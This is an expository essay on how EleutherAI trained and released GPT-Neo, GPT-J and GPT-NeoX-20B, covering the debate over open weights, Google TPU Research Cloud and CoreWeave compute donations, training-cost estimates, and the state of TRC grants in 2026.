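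Other researchers chose GPT-Neo for the same reason. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) tested a filter that stops a model from copying common ten-token sequences from its training text. Building the filter requires a list of those sequences, which outsiders cannot compile for a model with secret training text, so the paper used GPT-Neo. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) looked for memorised paragraphs in the individual weights of the 125-million-parameter model, which had memorised plenty of text and was small enough to examine closely. A survey, *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), found that studies of memorisation used GPT-Neo and Pythia, a later EleutherAI family, more than any other models.

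### The argument over releasing the weights

In July, InfoQ (2021) reported that Leahy had written a public defence of EleutherAI's policy in response to concerns about misuse. The defence, EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*, is about the group's plan to release a model as large as GPT-3, but most of it also applies to GPT-Neo.

The main argument for release was that some safety research requires the model itself. An API returns text, but researchers studying how a network produces that text need to see its parameters and internal calculations. EleutherAI wanted this research to start before models became truly dangerous. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so the group was confident that models of that size were safe enough to study. It said it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a model might do.

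The memorisation research supports this argument well. It gives less support to EleutherAI's further claim that researchers needed *large* models because some abilities appear only at scale, since the smallest GPT-Neo was useful for being small. People also used the weights outside safety research. Hendrycks and colleagues used them to build a better programming model, though only to measure how good it was.

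EleutherAI also argued that keeping the weights private would achieve little. It attributed more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 to the publication of OpenAI's paper, which had shown that a simple design worked at great scale. Well-funded organisations could now build their own models, and EleutherAI named six as evidence that they were doing so. Meta's release of OPT in 2022, with versions of up to 175 billion parameters, seems to confirm the prediction, although Meta used some of the same text as the Pile, so OPT does not show what would have happened if EleutherAI had published nothing.

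The argument is weaker when applied to people without much money. EleutherAI wrote that if volunteers with donated compute could build such a model, "then just about anyone can". But few people had donated compute, or the roughly $147,000 it would have cost to rent the machines for the two large GPT-Neo models. A spammer who could never have trained GPT-Neo could download it for free. EleutherAI answered that the most dangerous 1% of actors probably do more than 99% of the harm, and that nobody can keep the technology from them. It gave no data for either figure.

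Finally, EleutherAI argued that society has to learn to cope with cheap fake text, as it had with edited photographs. It called language models a "Photoshop for text" and dismissed restrictions on them as security theatre while troll farms remained cheap. During the earlier dispute over GPT-2, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* had questioned the comparison with Photoshop. One difference is that a forger has to edit each photograph, while a language model can write thousands of messages unattended.

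It is hard to say how much people misused GPT-Neo. EleutherAI warned users that the model could produce offensive text and advised them to have a person check its output, but it could not enforce this or see what they generated. The lack of a famous scandal is therefore only weak evidence that the release was harmless. The danger was probably smaller because the model's ability was limited and because the Pile was already public, so anyone looking for personal details in it could search the text directly.

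Critics of open releases also worry that copying closed models speeds up competition between developers. GPT-Neo's weights probably did little to speed up the leading companies, which already had much larger models. The Pile may have mattered more, because it gave other developers a large text collection they would otherwise have had to assemble themselves.

OpenAI's point that a developer cannot take back released weights proved correct on a small scale. After EleutherAI withdrew the 350-million-parameter GPT-Neo, a Hugging Face user called xhyi posted a copy, *GPT NEO 350M*, with the note "I am keeping it".

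## Where the free compute ran out, 2021 to 2026

GPT-Neo stopped at 2.7 billion parameters, and reproducing the full GPT-3 on the same hardware would have taken about two years. OpenAI used about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs to train GPT-3. A v3-256 slice, which EleutherAI probably used for GPT-Neo, has a peak speed of 15.7 petaflops. At 30% of that peak, the training would take 772 days. Renting the slice for that long at the 2020 list price of $1 per core per hour would have cost about $4.7 million.

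A bigger machine would have finished sooner for the same total cost. Google had full v3 pods, each eight times the size of a v3-256. At the same efficiency, one pod could have trained GPT-3 in about 96 days.

EleutherAI wrote in the README for its code that GPT-Neo could technically run a training step at more than 200 billion parameters, though very inefficiently. Like the unfinished run at 100 billion parameters, a single step is weak evidence that the group could train such a model. Training on 300 billion tokens at GPT-3's batch size of about 3.15 million tokens takes some 95,000 steps. With 200 billion parameters, each step would take 13 minutes on a v3-256 even at 30% of peak speed, and the whole run would take 2.4 years. Training can also become unstable after a month, which can't be predicted from one step.

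### The limits of a TFRC grant

Google granted TFRC quota only for a limited time, so a two-year run would have depended on repeated renewals. EleutherAI's TPUs were also preemptible. The student who trained ALGPT-2 in 2020 lost the slice every 24 hours. At that rate, a 772-day run would restart about 770 times. If each restart wasted half an hour, the run would take another 16 days.

Having quota did not guarantee getting a machine. In *Availability of TPUv3 for TRC participants*, an undated post on a Google forum, a user called gzhu06 described requesting a v3-256 for days and getting only the reply "no capacity", although such requests had worked well for months before. The answer on the forum was to send the programme's support team the project's timeline, objectives and requirements. Google's staff therefore decided how large a project could become. Their discretion had helped Leahy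 in 2019, but he had no right to a larger machine.

As Stone had warned in 2019, the grant covered only the TPUs. Users still had to pay for data storage and an ordinary cloud machine to control the TPUs. According to Google's FAQ for the programme, these costs are "generally minimal", which is probably true for small projects. But for a model with 200 billion parameters, one saved copy with Adam's running averages takes up 2.4 TB at 32 bits per number. Keeping 100 copies to study how the model changed during training would take 240 TB.

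Software was another constraint, since EleutherAI had written GPT-Neo for TensorFlow and TPUs, but Google eased this constraint. By mid-2021 it had renamed the programme the TPU Research Cloud (TRC), and an early version of its *TPU Research Cloud* page listed PyTorch, Julia and JAX alongside TensorFlow. TFRC members joined TRC automatically.

### CoreWeave's offer

EleutherAI had already found a second donor in CoreWeave, a cloud company specialising in Nvidia GPUs. On 2 January 2021, the day after the Pile paper came out, the group announced that CoreWeave would provide the hardware for a model on GPT-3's scale. Stella Biderman set out the terms in a message that EleutherAI later republished. Neither side would pay the other, but EleutherAI would thank CoreWeave "very loudly", publish the weights, and distil the model, which means training a smaller one that imitates it and is cheaper to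 run. Biderman said the group had planned to do the last two anyway, and that CoreWeave was keen on open-source code and on "breaking Microsoft's monopoly".

Leahy explained what CoreWeave wanted from the deal in an interview for *The artefacts of intelligence*, a 2022 Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work. CoreWeave wanted to rent GPUs to people training large models but had no machine-learning engineers of its own. EleutherAI would test the hardware and work out what such training required, and CoreWeave would then buy the equipment. Google had made a similar request when it asked TFRC users for feedback. But CoreWeave's offer specified the size of the model, while Google lent a quantity of machine time and left the group to find out what it could train with it.

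The group started writing new code for GPUs, called GPT-NeoX. By July 2021 the code could handle models with 175 billion parameters or more, according to EleutherAI, but a worldwide GPU shortage had delayed the hardware.

### GPT-J, June 2021

While it waited, EleutherAI used its spare TPUs for one more model. Aran Komatsuzaki proposed the project and planned the design, and Ben Wang wrote a new program in JAX for models below 20 billion parameters. They released the model, GPT-J-6B, in June 2021.

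Wang trained it on a v3-256 for about five weeks, on 402 billion tokens from the Pile. TRC lent the slice, which would have cost around $215,000 to rent for that long at the 2020 price. In the model description on Hugging Face, Wang and Komatsuzaki also thank Google's Cloud TPU team for early access to Cloud TPU VMs, a new service that let users work directly on the computers attached to the TPUs.

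Komatsuzaki published training speeds for GPT-J and GPT-Neo on the same hardware. The last two columns below are calculated from those speeds, at six operations per parameter per token, on the assumption that a 175-billion-parameter model would run equally efficiently.

| Model and software | Tokens per second | Useful petaflops | Time to train GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B, Mesh TensorFlow | 148,000 | 2.4 | About 4 years |
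| GPT-J-6B, JAX | 151,000 | 5.4 | About 1.8 years |

The GPT-Neo figure is about 15% of the slice's peak. If the original run was that slow, training the 2.7-billion-parameter model took about 33 days, and renting the slice would have cost about $200,000. At 20 to 40% of peak, the cost would have been $77,000 to $154,000.

GPT-J got more than twice as much arithmetic out of the same chips, but JAX was only part of the reason. Larger models tend to keep the chips busier. Wang and Komatsuzaki also made each attention head twice as wide as in a GPT-3 model of similar size, which noticeably increased speed, and they rearranged the layers. In GPT-3, each layer runs attention first, then passes the result to a second block of calculations, called the feed-forward block. When several cores share the model, they have to stop and add up their partial totals after each block. In GPT-J, both blocks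 start from the same input, so the cores can add up everything at once. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) reported in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that this change alone made training 15% faster.

Komatsuzaki considered the saving in labour just as important, and wrote that the project had needed far fewer person-hours than other large models. EleutherAI agreed that JAX had "far less footguns" than Mesh TensorFlow, meaning fewer features that made it easy for programmers to introduce bugs.

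GPT-J also came much closer than GPT-Neo to matching a GPT-3 model of similar size. GPT-Neo 2.7B had only roughly matched a GPT-3 model half its size. GPT-J scored within 1.5 percentage points of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on LAMBADA, HellaSwag and PIQA, and slightly higher on Winogrande, but used about 25% more training compute than that model.

Better software had removed one limit, but the size of the grant still limited EleutherAI. Even at GPT-J's training speed, training GPT-3 on the slice would have taken almost two years.

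### GPT-NeoX-20B, February 2022

CoreWeave finished the GPU cluster in the second half of 2021. The first results were poor, and EleutherAI spent two weeks getting the unfamiliar network between the machines to work well. The group wanted to keep every saved copy of the model but had not set aside enough storage, so members had to move old copies elsewhere by hand. More than once they forgot, and the run crashed. The group also left the training log public without announcing it, to see who would notice, and the first person to do so was apparently an anonymous user of the message board 4chan.

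The model had 20 billion parameters and trained on 96 Nvidia A100 GPUs. At 16 bytes per parameter, it needed 320 GB of memory, while each GPU had 40 GB. Black and colleagues split each copy of the model across eight GPUs, so the 96 GPUs held 12 copies. They divided the layers into four consecutive groups, which is called pipeline parallelism, and shared each group between two GPUs. This split alone would have filled every GPU's memory, leaving no space for intermediate results, so they also divided the optimiser's stored numbers among the 12 copies, with each holding a twelfth.

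The group lacked the resources for test runs at full size, so it took its main settings from GPT-3, choosing a learning rate between those OpenAI had used for its 13- and 175-billion-parameter models. When training was too far along to restart, the group found that a mistake in the code had given each layer two separate normalisation steps instead of a shared one. Small experiments later suggested that the mistake was harmless.

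Black and colleagues give enough detail to estimate GPT-NeoX-20B's training compute in two ways. The run had 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, or 472 billion tokens in all. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 5.7 × 10²² FLOPs. Alternatively, 96 GPUs running at 117 teraflops each for 1,830 hours would perform 7.4 × 10²² FLOPs. By either estimate, the model used roughly a fifth of GPT-3's training compute.

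| Model | Hardware | Training FLOPs | Share of GPT-3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Probably a TPU v3-256 | 6.8 × 10²¹ | 2% |
| GPT-J-6B | TPU v3-256 | 1.5 × 10²² | 5% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 96 A100 GPUs | 5.7–7.4 × 10²² | 18–24% |

The GPUs did not remove the limit on compute either. Together they ran at about 11 petaflops, twice the speed that GPT-J had reached on free TPUs. At that rate, training GPT-3 would have taken almost 11 months, excluding preparation. For GPT-NeoX-20B, scaling tests, debugging and evaluation used the equivalent of another 920 hours on the cluster, half as long as the training run.

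EleutherAI released the weights on 9 February 2022. Black and colleagues believed the model was the largest of its type that anyone could freely download. With no examples in the prompt, it scored 72.0% on LAMBADA, against 75.2% for the largest GPT-3 model in OpenAI's API. The gap was much wider on TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions, where it scored 25.9% against 40.9%.

EleutherAI never trained a model with 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3. Meta released OPT in May 2022, and by the end of that year GPT-NeoX-20B was tied for sixth-largest public model, while the largest was as big as GPT-3. Researchers no longer depended on EleutherAI for large public models, so the group moved on to studying how models work.

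EleutherAI was losing volunteers too. Leahy had left to found Conjecture, an AI safety company, and Wang and Gao had joined OpenAI. Biderman concluded that it was very hard to keep volunteers after teaching them skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. She spent the summer of 2022 planning to turn EleutherAI into a non-profit institute.

### Compute and the power of donors

Compute was probably the main obstacle for anyone who wanted to copy GPT-3. EleutherAI had code for a 175-billion-parameter model months before it had any GPUs to run it on. By September 2022 there were about a dozen other models of roughly GPT-3's class, nearly all from companies such as DeepMind, Google, Meta, Baidu and Naver. The exceptions had sponsors. BLOOM, from an open collaboration started by Hugging Face, relied on about €3 million of supercomputer time from French state agencies, and Tsinghua University's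 GLM-130B used computing power from Zhipu AI, a Chinese start-up.

Training at this scale took skilled engineers as well as compute, although free software from Nvidia and Microsoft, which GPT-NeoX used, had made the work easier. Sid Black estimated that with more GPUs, EleutherAI would have had only about a 40 to 50% chance of replicating GPT-3. Willingness also mattered. Google had plenty of TPUs, but its research division did not publish a model clearly better than GPT-3 until April 2022.

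If compute is the bottleneck, a donor can determine which models outsiders can build without telling them what to build. Google did not choose GPT-J's size, but a v3-256 could train a model with 6 billion parameters in five weeks, while one with 175 billion would have taken two years. That made the smaller model a fairly easy choice. The programme's current terms also give Google some formal control, since members must agree to follow Google's AI Principles.

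When GPT-J came out, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, called it "quite mysterious" in *Import AI 253* (Clark, 2021) that Google was supplying compute for copies of GPT-3 while barely acknowledging it. He asked whether Google wanted such models to spread across the internet, and who there had made the decision. EleutherAI had at least published its reasons, though Clark did not agree with all of them.

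There may have been no such decision. Leahy had received access for the GPT-2 project, and TFRC staff handled grants for many kinds of research. Google's influence would then have been less deliberate but just as large. But EleutherAI had two donors, so it could train GPT-J on one donor's machines while waiting for the other's.

### The TPU Research Cloud in 2026

TRC still exists in late 2026, but it is unclear whether new researchers can join. Google was still taking applications in November 2024 through a short online form, *Accelerate your research with the TPU Research Cloud*, and was giving compute to individuals until at least August 2025. That month, nor-blog (2025) described using a recent TRC grant to learn JAX and adapt the code for a contest in training a small GPT model as fast as possible. The author had never written code for TPUs before, much like Leahy six years earlier.

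By 30 May 2026, Google had closed the form to new responses. Its FAQ still invited anyone to sign up in July, but by August the "Apply now" buttons had disappeared from Google's *TPU Research Cloud* page, which otherwise described the programme as running. Google may have paused admissions, moved them elsewhere or begun inviting people directly. Existing members seem to have kept their access. awesomeskills.dev's *lijiajie-git/tpu-trc-quickstart*, a guide for people who have just received TRC quota, lists its last check as 11 June 2026, though this does not prove that Google was still making new grants.

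Google now has much more profitable uses for TPUs. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Google's own researchers, including teams at Google DeepMind, are competing for chips that the company also sells to Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic's deal alone covers up to a million seventh-generation chips, about 250 times as many as TFRC's original cluster of 1,000 four-chip boards. This demand could explain a pause in TRC admissions, but this is a guess, and TRC originally lent second- and third-generation chips, which are of little use to a company training a leading model in 2026.

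Google also supports machine-learning research and education with TPUs through awards. For the 2026 awards, it asked for a proposal of one or two pages by 30 June, with milestones, a budget and a plan for publication. It expected successful projects to release their work under an open-source licence. This process is more formal than Leahy's 2019 arrangement.

Academics can also apply for general cloud credits. The University of British Columbia's research-computing service, UBC ARC, says on its *Google Cloud Platform* page that Google gives the university's faculty, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers up to $5,000. At the 2020 price, $5,000 would pay for less than 20 hours on a v3-256, whereas GPT-J took five weeks to train.

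Public supercomputers are a closer match for the largest TFRC grants. Granted AI's *AI Compute Grants in 2026* (2026) describes APEX, a programme at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States that gives AI projects two years on the laboratory's Aurora supercomputer, subject to a review after the first. Each project also gets help from laboratory staff and a postdoctoral researcher paid by Argonne. Applicants must show that they need a machine that large and that their work applies AI to science in a new way. A group of hobbyists hoping to copy a company's language model would probably have struggled to qualify. The last call closed in February 2026.
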